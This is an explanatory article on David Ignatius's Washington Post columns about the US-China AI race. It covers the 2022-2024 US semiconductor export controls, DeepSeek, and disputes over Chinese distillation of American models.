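# David Ignatius on the US-China AI rivalry and semiconductor export controls

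## Who is David Ignatius, and what did the October 2022 chip controls do?

David Ignatius is an American journalist and novelist who writes a foreign affairs column for The Washington Post. Since at least 2018, he has written about China's work on artificial intelligence and Washington's attempts to stay ahead of it. Those attempts came to rely heavily on export controls, which are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence for it. The most important controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the means of making them.

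Ignatius came to the subject after covering intelligence and diplomacy rather than technology. He spent ten years at The Wall Street Journal, where his beats included the steel industry, the CIA, the Middle East and finally diplomacy. He moved to the Post in 1986, ran its foreign and later its business coverage, and started his column in 1999. His closeness to the intelligence world has drawn complaints. Melvin Goodman, a CIA veteran, called him "the mainstream media's apologist for the Central Intelligence Agency", although Ignatius has criticised the agency several times. The complaint is relevant to any column that relies on what officials told him.

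He has also written about a dozen thrillers. *The Quantum Spy*, which Kirkus Reviews lists for 7 November 2017, imagines a US-China race to build a quantum computer that could crack codes no ordinary computer can. According to Publishers Weekly, the American lead in the novel depends on a Seattle company that is really a CIA front, while corporate theft and a disgruntled CIA officer keep China close behind. Ignatius seems to have worried more about problems at home. The Aspen Institute reports that, at an event on the book, he put "an anti-intellectual mood in the United States" at the top of his list of threats. The later argument over AI chips shares the novel's premise that a single technology gives a large advantage to whichever country gets it first, and that the other side will steal what it cannot build.

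### The chips and the firms behind them

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, and almost all of that work is multiplication and addition on large arrays. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first developed for video games, can do thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. One GPU is still far too slow to train a large model, so developers connect thousands of them, and the chips must constantly exchange partial results. Training speed therefore depends on how fast the chips communicate as well as how fast they calculate.

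Very few companies can supply each step of making such a chip. Two American firms, Nvidia and AMD, design the leading GPUs. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites an estimate that Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Its share was that high partly because customers who switched to another supplier would have to replace CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Chip designers everywhere depend on software from Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, which are all based in the United States, though Germany's Siemens owns Mentor.

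Nvidia and AMD don't run their own chip factories, so Taiwan's TSMC makes their advanced chips. TSMC uses machines from a few toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. ASML is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. American companies supply so much of this equipment that, according to CSIS, every advanced chip factory in the world depends critically on US technology, and that dependence gave Washington something to control.

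### "As large of a lead as possible"

For years the United States had not tried to make full use of that position. Under a "sliding scale" approach, China could buy better technology as the frontier moved, provided the United States stayed comfortably ahead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped this approach on 16 September 2022 in a speech to a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private group chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described the old aim as staying "only a couple of generations ahead". He said the country now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in basic technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

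This change is significant because, under a sliding scale, progress at the frontier eventually loosens the controls as restricted chips become ordinary. If the aim is the largest possible lead, the controls never reach a point where they loosen, and slowing China down serves the policy as well as speeding America up does. Sullivan also drew on the technology restrictions imposed on Russia earlier that year, which he credited with forcing it to put dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary as well as deny it technology.

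### What the rules of 7 October covered

Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, published the rules as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The stated reasons were China's use of advanced computing in nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, military planning and mass surveillance. Officials also pointed to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of breaking down barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, which is why the controls covered the whole country and not just the army. Earlier attempts to separate civilian from military buyers had gone badly. After the Obama administration barred Intel from selling high-end processors to a Chinese military university in 2015, the university bought them through shell companies and kept building supercomputers with them, according to CSIS.

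**AI chips.** A chip needed a licence for China if it passed two tests together. It had to exchange data with other chips (memory aside) at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to reach a processing score of 4,800. The score is the number of bits in each operation multiplied by the chip's maximum speed in trillions of operations per second:

bits per operation × trillions of operations per second ≥ 4,800

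So 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits reach the limit exactly, as do 300 trillion at 16 bits. Nvidia's A100, rated at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scored 4,992 and exceeded the limit. If a chip could work at several precisions, its highest score counted. The link-speed test was meant to exempt powerful chips built for single machines, such as game consoles, and cover those that data centres network together.

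The Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed most licence applications under a "presumption of denial", so in practice the licence requirement stopped sales. Sellers also needed a licence for weaker chips if they knew the chips were going into a Chinese supercomputer. The bureau defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision computing power (100 thousand trillion calculations per second) within 41,600 cubic feet.

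The October 2022 controls restricted China's use of American chip design software most strongly at the manufacturing stage. If American software had gone into a high-end AI chip, no factory abroad could make that chip for a Chinese customer without a US licence. This applied even if the designer had bought the software years earlier or pirated it. The controls also covered software specially designed for developing or producing the restricted items, and 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, the government's register of foreign parties that need special licences, already faced near-certain refusal. CSIS describes this part of the controls as choking off China's access to American chip design software, which makes it sound more direct than it was.

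**Manufacturing equipment.** Could China then make the chips at home? The bureau put certain advanced machines under licence for the entire country. It went further with any Chinese factory that made chips beyond one of these limits:

- logic chips (processors) at the 16/14-nanometre generation or better, or with non-planar transistors;
- NAND flash memory, used for storage, with 128 layers or more;
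- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at 18 nanometres or less.

Suppliers needed a licence to send those factories anything under US export jurisdiction, including fairly ordinary tools and spare parts. Applications to supply plants in China owned by American or certain allied companies were reviewed case by case instead of being presumed refused.

The limit on logic chips covered technology that China already had. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, had reached mass production at 14 nanometres that same year, eight years after Intel. CSIS read the rule as an attempt to shut down that production line and so reduce China's capability below its existing level. Sullivan's September wording was consistent with this aim, though he had not stated it explicitly.

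**Components for Chinese toolmakers.** To make it harder for China to build the machines it could not buy, the controls required exporters to get a licence to supply any item under US jurisdiction that they knew would be used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China. CSIS considered this the most durable American advantage, since a Chinese equipment industry without US parts would have to repeat some seventy years of work.

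From 12 October 2022, **"US persons"** (American citizens, permanent residents and companies, wherever they are) needed a licence to ship, help ship or service equipment for the restricted factories, even if the equipment was entirely foreign and outside American jurisdiction. An American engineer, for example, needed a licence to keep repairing a Japanese machine at an advanced Chinese plant. This matters because chipmaking tools need constant attention from the supplier's staff.

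The legal argument was a stretch, or at least new. Congress had authorised controls on Americans' support for things like nuclear weapons and missiles, and those controls had generally applied only when the person knew about the forbidden use. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that military-civil fusion made the use hard to know. It therefore gave public notice that helping to make advanced chips in China could amount to supporting weapons programmes, and required a licence for such help even when nobody could establish the chips' final use.

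The bureau extended the controls to chips that never enter the United States by using the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, US law covers an item made abroad if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The United States had used the rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in 2020. The October 2022 controls applied it to advanced computing chips bound for anyone in China, to parts for Chinese supercomputers, and to a wider range of goods for the 28 listed organisations. Practically every advanced factory uses some American equipment, so TSMC in Taiwan had to treat a restricted Chinese order much as a factory in Arizona would.

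### The small yard

Sullivan gave the policy its public name, "small yard, high fence", on 12 October in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the Biden-Harris Administration's National Security Strategy* (2022). He told his audience that think tanks and universities had been citing the concept for years and that the administration was "now implementing it", though people often credit him with the phrase. The yard is the set of protected technologies, and the fence is how strictly they are protected. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a journal article that compares these controls with those of the Cold War, describes the idea as cutting off advanced technology with military relevance while leaving broader trade with China open.

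The yard was small in terms of products, since the controls covered a narrow band of chips and the tools to make them. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a second CSIS study, lists continued sales of less advanced chips among the policy's deliberate aims, because those sales limit the damage to American companies' revenue. But the range of customers affected was much larger, since the ban on AI chips applied to every Chinese internet company as well as the army.

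Restricting only a "small yard" of technologies is also in tension with seeking the largest possible lead. Chips are useful for nearly everything, the frontier keeps moving, and each workaround is a reason to widen the restrictions. The objection is stronger in a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), published at the end of Biden's term. According to the commentary, the administration wanted to transform technology competition without upsetting the world economy, and was falling short on both goals.

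### Tightening in 2023 and 2024

Nvidia found the first workaround, which was legal. The controls restricted a chip only if it met both tests, so Nvidia cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It later did the same with a similar version of its newer H100. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that the bureau itself concluded that the permitted chips allowed AI training very close to the cutting edge. Smuggling and the rental of restricted chips through cloud services were also problems.

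On 17 October 2023 the government dropped the link-speed test. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new threshold for "performance density". Density is roughly processing power divided by the area of the chip, so a seller could no longer split one forbidden chip into several small ones that each passed. The bureau also required notice of sales of chips just under the limits, added more types of manufacturing equipment, and extended the chip controls to Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Foreign subsidiaries of companies based in those places lost their exemption.

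The revision of 2 December 2024 mainly targeted China's ability to make its own chips, the purpose stated in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). By MeriTalk's count, it imposed controls on 24 more types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software tools, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps an AI processor supplied with data.

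The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) suggests why officials thought this necessary. Chinese firms had been stockpiling equipment, and factories with ties to Huawei had stayed off the Entity List. ChangXin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory, had reportedly recalculated its chips' features to fall outside the 2022 limits.

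## How did he judge China's progress in AI?

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, released a national plan for developing AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fear of losing an AI race to that year and argues that the fear may rest on a misreading of China's aims. Ignatius took up the subject in 2018. He mostly reported the fears of officials, executives and analysts, and by 2022 he seems to have become less sure that they were right.

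### Two warnings in 2018

The Post ran *The Chinese threat that an aircraft carrier can't stop* on 7 August 2018. Ignatius had just attended the Aspen Strategy Group's annual meeting of current and former security officials and a few journalists. He concluded that high-tech warfare had already arrived and that "China is poised to dominate it". His main source was Christian Brose, staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Brose thought the Pentagon relied too much on a few expensive crewed ships and aircraft, and wanted it to buy large numbers of cheap autonomous machines. He later became president of Anduril, a company that makes such machines.

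Most of the column's figures measure the Pentagon's budget, not China's abilities. Brose calculated that only .006 percent of a $74 billion request for new spending would go to science and technology. Taken literally, that is about $4.4 million, so he may have meant 0.6 percent. The National Science Foundation estimated that major weapons systems took 81 percent of the Pentagon's research and development money in 2015. These figures support a complaint about American priorities, but the United States could spend its money badly and still be ahead of China.

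Ignatius's only evidence about the quality of Chinese AI was his statement that Chinese companies had won an object-detection competition, which he didn't name, two years running. The best fit is the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual academic contest, since teams from Chinese institutions came first in its main object-detection event in 2016 and 2017. Entrants trained a program on labelled photographs and then ran it on new ones. The program had to draw a box around every object from a list of 200 categories and name it. It gained credit when its box overlapped the object's true position closely enough, and lost credit for false alarms.

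Winning showed that Chinese researchers had joined the leaders in a branch of AI with obvious military uses, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage. It was weak evidence that China led in AI as a whole, let alone in warfare, because the contest covered one narrow task on still photographs and the result also depended on which laboratories chose to enter. Even so, Daily Caller News Foundation's *The US Is Losing Its 'Sputnik Moment' To China* repeated the claim alongside figures on China's spending on 5G networks, under a much gloomier headline than Ignatius's.

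Ignatius also saw dangers besides falling behind. He praised a paper by Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, who warned that AI weapons would cause accidents and create new risks of losing control, and argued that their designers should therefore plan for failure.

In *China's application of AI should be a Sputnik moment*, published on 6 November 2018, Ignatius argued that China, as a command economy, could direct money and its best people into AI, while the frail American response "exists mostly on paper". The title refers to the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States. Congress had passed legislation for a national AI commission, but the commission had not yet begun work. The Pentagon planned to spend $1.75 billion over six years on a new AI centre, which critics feared was far too little. Google had withdrawn from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to develop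 battlefield algorithms, after its employees protested.

This claim was about how quickly China was applying AI, and Ignatius wrote in the column that America began with the technological lead. The Day, a Connecticut newspaper, reprinted the column under a new headline that lost this distinction, *China's lead on AI catching U.S. unprepared*.

The people Ignatius quoted wanted a bigger national effort. Ashton Carter, a former defence secretary, suggested an "AI Czar". Robert Work, Carter's former deputy, wanted the Pentagon to pay for technical training in return for part-time service. Paul Scharre of CNAS said that China had a national strategy and was carrying it out, while America had no overarching policy. They had relevant experience, but they were speaking about how America organised its effort, and Ignatius quoted nobody in either column who worked on AI in China. An AI company, SparkCognition,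 also sponsored the November conference.

Amy Webb, who was about to publish a book on the largest American and Chinese AI companies, made the most specific argument for a Chinese advantage. She called China "the OPEC of data", meaning that a surveillance state could collect endless records of people's behaviour for machines to learn from. This made some sense for the AI of 2018, since face-recognition systems improve with more labelled faces and a government with cameras everywhere can supply them. The argument applies less well to the language models that later came to dominate the field, because they learn first from enormous amounts of text, much of it on the public internet, where American developers could collect it too.

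### Was China damaging itself?

By November 2021 Ignatius was asking whether Xi Jinping had begun to weaken the industry his earlier columns had presented as a threat. *Xi's Heavy-Handed Reforms of China's Tech Sector* (2021) describes a year of pressure on internet companies. Regulators had stopped the share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba founder Jack Ma's financial company, and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. They had also summoned 34 internet companies and demanded self-criticism. Alibaba's shares had fallen nearly 41 percent in a year, those of the ride-hailing company Didi 47 percent since July, and Tencent's about 40 percent since February.

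Ignatius thought some of Xi's complaints were fair, including that internet companies had produced games and billionaires instead of a real technological revolution. But he worried that Xi's methods might hurt China. A police state that preferred obedient executives might get fewer breakthrough ideas from them, and a talented Chinese computer scientist at Stanford or Google might now think twice about going home, which was the "upside" for the United States.

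His sources disagreed more than his 2018 sources had. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, expected the campaign to slow the industry without killing it. An unnamed senior US official said that Xi was taking incredible risks but had an "enormous margin for error". Christopher Schroeder, an investor in regular contact with young Chinese founders, doubted that start-ups would slow down at all. Christopher Johnson, a former CIA analyst, said that Xi wanted less effort to go into social media and shopping and more into core technologies such as semiconductors, in which China was to become self-reliant. If Johnson was right, a fall in Alibaba's share price could mean that the policy was working as Xi intended.

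The column doesn't mention AI, and share prices are a poor guide to research. Schroeder's view has held up best. Alibaba, the company Xi's regulators hit hardest, later built Qwen, one of the best-known families of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The crackdown may still have deprived China of companies or people it would otherwise have had, but that is much harder to observe.

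### "What does losing look like?"

The bleakest forecast Ignatius gave came from a new study by Eric Schmidt's SCSP, which he reported on in September 2022 in *What If the United States Loses the AI Race Against China?* (2022). Sullivan addressed the group's summit that month. Ignatius had covered Schmidt's earlier, official commission in *A Quiet U.S. Mobilization Against China* (2021), and in May 2024 he was the keynote guest at SCSP's first AI Expo, according to Washington AI Network's *Ep. 18*.

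The SCSP study argued that without "targeted action" the United States was unlikely to close its technology gaps with China and would fall behind in AI. Its section on losing described a world in which China captures trillions of dollars from new technologies, draws American allies into its orbit, cuts off supplies of microelectronics and annexes Taiwan. Even part of this, it said, would make for "a darker place". The study's explanation was that America had great strengths in its companies and universities, but no person or process in government was responsible for turning them into a technological advantage.

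As Ignatius presents it, the argument shifts between several claims. The aim of closing "growing technology gaps" implies that America was already behind in some fields. Schmidt thought the CHIPS and Science Act, the new subsidy law for American chipmaking, would not be enough to reclaim the lead, which implies that America had already lost it. Mac Thornberry, a former Republican congressman who advised the project, said only that "if we continue on the current path, we lose". These claims need different evidence, and the column gives no measurements for any of them, such as comparisons of models, chips, researchers or spending. The closest it comes is Schmidt's remark that China "has a Chips Act every year", which is about spending rather than results.

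Ignatius noticed some of the weaknesses himself, writing that such scenarios might overstate China's advantage, given its slowing growth, ageing population and clumsy regulation of technology. He also reported critics' charge that Schmidt, a former head of Google who had paid for the study, was asking for public money that would help already profitable technology companies. He concluded that it was "hard to say" whether America was really losing, but valued the study as a reminder of the dangers of misplaced optimism. Those dangers are a defensible reason to take precautions, but he left open how likely the feared outcome was, and therefore how much precaution was justified.

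Events soon went against the simple version of the forecast. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and American companies have stayed at the front of the field since. SCSP can reply that it predicted failure only if policy did not change, and policy did change within weeks. The forecast is therefore hard to refute, but American success doesn't confirm it either.

### DeepSeek and the Sputnik comparison

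The comparison with Sputnik came back on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of steps before it answers. To make R1, DeepSeek started with V3, its general-purpose model, and gave it many problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The training reinforced attempts that ended in correct answers, and the model gradually began to write longer workings and correct its own mistakes.

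In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Charles Mok of Stanford judged DeepSeek's R1 to be on a par with OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek's V3 to be on a par with GPT-4o, at a small fraction of the price. Investors concluded that AI companies might need fewer chips than expected. On 27 January, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value.

R1 matched a model that OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier, but the company had already announced a stronger successor, o3, in December.

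DeepSeek's technical papers identify the chips as Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and staff. Its engineers saved computing power by using only a small part of the network for each piece of text and by doing much of the arithmetic at low precision. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until the October 2023 revision, so by DeepSeek's account, the Chinese company did not need smuggled chips for this work.

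Yasir Atalan, in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, did not think DeepSeek's breakthrough was the Sputnik moment Ignatius had written about. The Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American help, whereas DeepSeek used American chips and drew on research both countries share. A satellite launch is also a single event, while AI companies overtake one another every few months. DeepSeek also published R1's parameters, so American developers could study the model and build on it. Atalan expected China to struggle to offer AI services worldwide, because answering users' questions takes a great deal of computing power even when training does not.

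These objections weaken the analogy more than the rest of what Ignatius wrote in 2018. He was right that China could compete seriously in AI, but his explanation, a command economy directing its best brains, fits DeepSeek badly because the company grew out of a private hedge fund. Atalan suspected the government of coordinating R1's release with those of three other Chinese laboratories that month, but that would be a much smaller achievement than planning the invention itself.

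### How far behind is China in 2026?

The most useful measure of the gap is how long Chinese models take to match the abilities of American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Such estimates cover only released models, so they miss any that companies keep for their own use. They also depend on tests that developers may have prepared for.

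Later descriptions are less exact and don't entirely agree. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (May 2026) said that Chinese developers had "closed the gap". The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, in a column summarised by Newser's *Op-Ed*, put China "only months" behind and thought it might be ahead in industrial uses such as mining and railway maintenance. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, was more modest. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (October 2026) that he had wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that worried American companies. On this evidence, China was still behind in late 2026, probably by months rather than years.

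Whether a delay of some months matters much is a separate dispute, and Brose now argues that it could matter enormously. In *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026), a Post column by Marc Thiessen, he says that AI that helps build better AI could give the leader a lead that nobody else can ever close. Chinese companies have stayed close behind so far, but past delays may be a poor guide to the stage of self-improvement that Brose describes.

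Ignatius compared the two countries again on 21 May 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing. He wrote of their national power in general that "China isn't as strong as it appeared in Beijing, and America isn't as weak". His longtime critic Melvin Goodman (2026), in *The Washington Post's David Ignatius Underestimates Xi Jinping*, replied that China was in the stronger position, largely because American weapons makers need its rare-earth minerals. Neither the quoted line nor Goodman's reply deals with AI.

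### How much came from American models?

American officials explain the small gap in a way the 2018 columns did not, saying that Chinese companies have relied heavily on distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is far cheaper than finding out by experiment how to get such answers. Distillation is a normal technique, and DeepSeek itself published several small models that it had trained on R1's output. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, which the terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict.

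On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that the United States was finding American "watermarks" inside Chinese models (Washington Examiner, *Washington's anti-China tech strategy is built on a dangerous illusion*, 2026). Two days after the accusation, *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (The Free Press, 2026) described the practice as part of a familiar pattern of stolen technology, state subsidies and cheap exports.

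The size of distillation's effect on China's progress is much less certain than its existence. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Reuters (November 2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one cause among several. Neither view came with a figure for distillation's share of the progress.

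Even if traces of an American model show that a Chinese developer used its answers, nobody can tell from them how good the Chinese model would have been otherwise. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American material, and only the Chinese companies are in a position to do that. Distillation, or training on another model's answers, also can't account for everything DeepSeek did. It doesn't speed up slow links between chips, and the developer still needs a capable model of its own to train.

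## What did he think of Biden's technology strategy and the chip controls?

Ignatius supported the main ideas of Biden's technology strategy within weeks of the inauguration, and his chief complaint in 2021 was that the administration acted on them too slowly. His view of the October 2022 controls is much less clear. He had approved of keeping American technology from Huawei, but he doesn't judge the controls themselves in any known column.

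### An alliance of techno-democracies

In his February 2021 column *An Alliance of Techno-Democracies*, Ignatius described a plan for technologically advanced democracies to set rules for technology together and compete with China, so that an authoritarian state would not dominate the field. The White House and State Department were still discussing the plan, but Sullivan and Antony Blinken, the new secretary of state, strongly backed it.

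Part of the plan continued what the Trump administration had started. Washington would keep pressing allies not to buy Huawei's 5G equipment, and would deny Huawei and other Chinese companies the West's most advanced technology, including high-end semiconductors. Biden's officials also wanted to give other countries something else to buy, perhaps through joint ventures with Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. In a privately circulated paper, a group led by Eric Schmidt and Jared Cohen, a Google executive, also proposed an international corporation to help countries pay for Western products, and "trust zones" for sharing research with countries that agreed not to buy from Huawei.

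Ignatius compared the strategy with Washington's response to Japanese steelmakers, which he had watched "devour" the American industry 45 years earlier. Washington's answer then was tariffs, which he thought would have hurt consumers. He found the new plan "much more sensible" because it would use investment to make American technology companies more competitive. That is a fair argument for the investment, but it doesn't support the export controls, since Washington never tried to save American steel by stopping Japan from buying what it needed to make its own.

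He concluded that the alliance was "a creative and sensible plan" that would need "very careful management". He expected critics to object that it resembled industrial policy (government use of subsidies, investment and rules to build up chosen industries). He also saw that it would deliberately separate parts of the American and Chinese economies, which people in Washington call decoupling. His "nagging fear" was that attempts to deny countries markets and raw materials can lead to conflict. He gave no example, but the best known is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941, about four months before Pearl Harbor.

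China has since answered with embargoes of its own. In December 2024, one day after Washington tightened the chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It restricted rare-earth exports in 2025, during a wider trade dispute. These steps have not led to war, but they have made each country more willing to withhold materials the other needs, which is close to the pattern Ignatius worried about.

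Cohen and Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, had proposed a "T-12" of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Ignatius didn't mention that their list left out the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC. This was a problem for chip controls, which depended far more on a few particular suppliers than on a broad group of democracies. The United States imposed the October 2022 controls alone, then persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict equipment exports in 2023.

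### The turn to industrial policy

A month later Ignatius wrote *A Quiet U.S. Mobilization Against China*, about the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created and Schmidt chaired. He argued that the United States was adopting its own version of industrial policy "without much public debate". Congress had already put nineteen of the commission's recommendations into a defence law, including potentially billions of dollars for chip factories. The commission also wanted the government to increase its funding for AI research to $32 billion by 2026 and create a new technology council under the vice president.

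The White House agreed with the general direction but preferred to work through its existing councils. Ignatius thought the proposed mobilisation was similar in scale to the Manhattan Project. The cost is comparable, since that project cost roughly $30 billion in today's dollars. But it made one product, the atomic bomb, for one customer, while the commission wanted to strengthen a whole commercial industry.

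Ignatius was right about the direction of policy. Sullivan later said in the ChinaTalk interview *Jake Sullivan* that he had been unusual among national security advisers in acting as "an advocate, a designer" and to some extent an implementer of domestic industrial policy, including on chips. Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022.

Ignatius was enthusiastic about the commission's ideas but feared that government intervention could burden America's best companies with "the dead weight and dysfunction of our broken political system". Later events gave some support to this fear. The Commerce Department did not complete its large awards to TSMC and Intel until November 2024, more than two years after the law passed. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's remaining grants into a government stake of about 10 percent.

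He was less critical of the commission itself. Its members included the chief executive of Oracle, the incoming chief executive of Amazon and senior figures from Microsoft and Google, and Ignatius said its recommendations mattered because these members were so prominent. He did not report the objection that their companies might profit from the spending until September 2022, when he wrote about Schmidt's next study.

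### "Agonizingly slow"

Ignatius had lost patience with the Biden administration by October 2021, when *Of course Biden's a globalist* (2021) called it "agonizingly slow" in turning its idea of a technology alliance into a strategy. A US-European technology council had met in Pittsburgh, the US had held a summit with India, Japan and Australia, and more than 30 countries had issued a joint statement on ransomware. He wanted one large initiative instead. A $52 billion plan for the chip industry, championed by Senator Mark Warner, had passed the Senate in June and then stalled in the House.

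He blamed politics for much of the delay. The administration had considered announcing a broad initiative at a meeting in Paris, but France was furious at losing a submarine contract with Australia. Democrats would not join the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement America had created, even though China now wanted to join. Ignatius also disliked talk of breaking up large technology companies, which he wanted as allies against China.

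Ignatius reported the officials' answer, which was reasonable. They said small announcements attracted less opposition from anti-globalists, and keeping them separate avoided the appearance of an anti-China bloc, which might scare off India or some European countries. Ignatius had written in March that European and Asian allies were anxious about joining an explicit alliance. In October he still thought it "silly for Biden to run scared of the 'globalist' label", but that addresses only the worry about voters at home, not the one about allies.

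### How close did he come to judging the controls?

Ignatius most clearly approved of denying technology to China in July 2021, fifteen months before the chip controls. He wrote in *A Criminal Case Against a Huawei Executive Poses a Test* (2021) that Biden had "been right to follow Trump" in keeping sensitive American hardware and software from Huawei. He also called American primacy in key technologies "an absolute priority" for any administration.

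That column was mainly about Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, whom Canada had arrested on fraud charges at Washington's request. Ignatius insisted that her case should depend on its legal merits and not serve as a proxy for the contest with Huawei. He thought the United States would probably lose a contest of "tit-for-tat realpolitik", since its strength was playing by the rules.

Ignatius could approve of the Huawei restrictions without supporting the October 2022 controls. He wanted Huawei restricted because of the danger that it would dominate the world's 5G networks. The controls applied to every buyer of advanced AI chips in China, most of whom posed no such danger. Someone who wants American primacy could support the controls or could think that they would drive China to build its own chip industry. The plan he praised in his February column was closer to the controls,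 because it would have denied high-end chips to "other Chinese companies" too, but it was only an outline, and this was one item among many.

*In Bali, Biden and Xi Probe For Guardrails* is the nearest known text from after the controls took effect. It is about the two presidents' meeting in Indonesia in November 2022. Xi told Biden that the Soviet Union had tried to cut China off from advanced technology in the 1960s, and that China had gone on to detonate a hydrogen bomb in 1967. Ignatius took Xi's point to be that the United States "might try a similar tech squeeze now" but China would manage on its own. He didn't say whether he agreed, or whether he thought the squeeze was a good idea.

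Xi's example is a poor guide to chips. A government needs only a few working hydrogen bombs and can ignore the cost, but a chip industry has to make millions of reliable products at a tolerable price while its foreign competitors keep improving.

### Where did his information come from?

Ignatius often learned about the strategy from the people carrying it out. In February 2021 he relied on an unnamed senior State Department official to explain the alliance's purpose, and he discussed the plan with other unnamed officials that week. In March his source for the administration's praise of the NSCAI's work was an unnamed senior official. For the Bali meeting he combined both governments' public summaries with accounts from officials with first-hand knowledge. He did not say which of them was the source of Xi's hydrogen bomb story.

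Other reporting supports the basic facts about the alliance. In a Wall Street Journal article of 28 February, *U.S. Enlists Allies to Counter China's Technology Push*, Davis (2021) wrote that preliminary conversations with allies had begun. But he too drew on senior administration officials, possibly the same ones Ignatius used. The two journalists' reports are good evidence that officials were pursuing the plan, but very little evidence that it would work. The people Ignatius named, such as Schmidt, Warner and Senator Marco Rubio, mostly wanted the government to do more, while his columns mention opponents of industrial policy only as unnamed "critics".

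Melvin Goodman called Ignatius an apologist for the CIA because of his intelligence coverage. Goodman cited Ignatius's criticism of the Obama administration for investigating the agency's part in torture, and his charitable explanation of why the agency had outsourced such work to private contractors. The journalist Glenn Greenwald has made similar complaints. But Ignatius also criticised the Bush administration's "enhanced interrogation techniques", and he has found fault with the CIA several times.

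None of this is evidence about his columns on chips. In the October 2021 column, he complained that Biden, like Trump, was using tariffs "as a bludgeon". That is a good counterexample to the suspicion that he gives officials the benefit of the doubt in both fields.

### Did the controls slow China down?

CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes how Washington wanted to keep China from obtaining high-end chips, acquiring the means to make them, and developing its own chipmaking equipment industry. The results differ a good deal among these aims.

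Early commentary was too confident. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, journalists and commentators described the restrictions as "a painful blow" that had "hobbled" Chinese chipmaking. The article also cites more specific reports of equipment shortages, severe bottlenecks and low yields, meaning too few of the chips produced worked. China's official statistics also showed chip output down 17 percent in January and February 2023 from a year earlier. That figure is weak evidence because it includes ordinary chips the controls didn't cover, and the whole chip industry was in a slump.

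The most famous evidence against the controls was Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone released without any announcement on 29 August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress* (Hogan, 2023) describes a teardown showing that SMIC had made the phone's processor with a 7-nanometre process, well beyond the 14-nanometre production that Washington had hoped to shut down. The analysis company TechInsights had already found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, so the phone's processor was not a sudden response to the controls.

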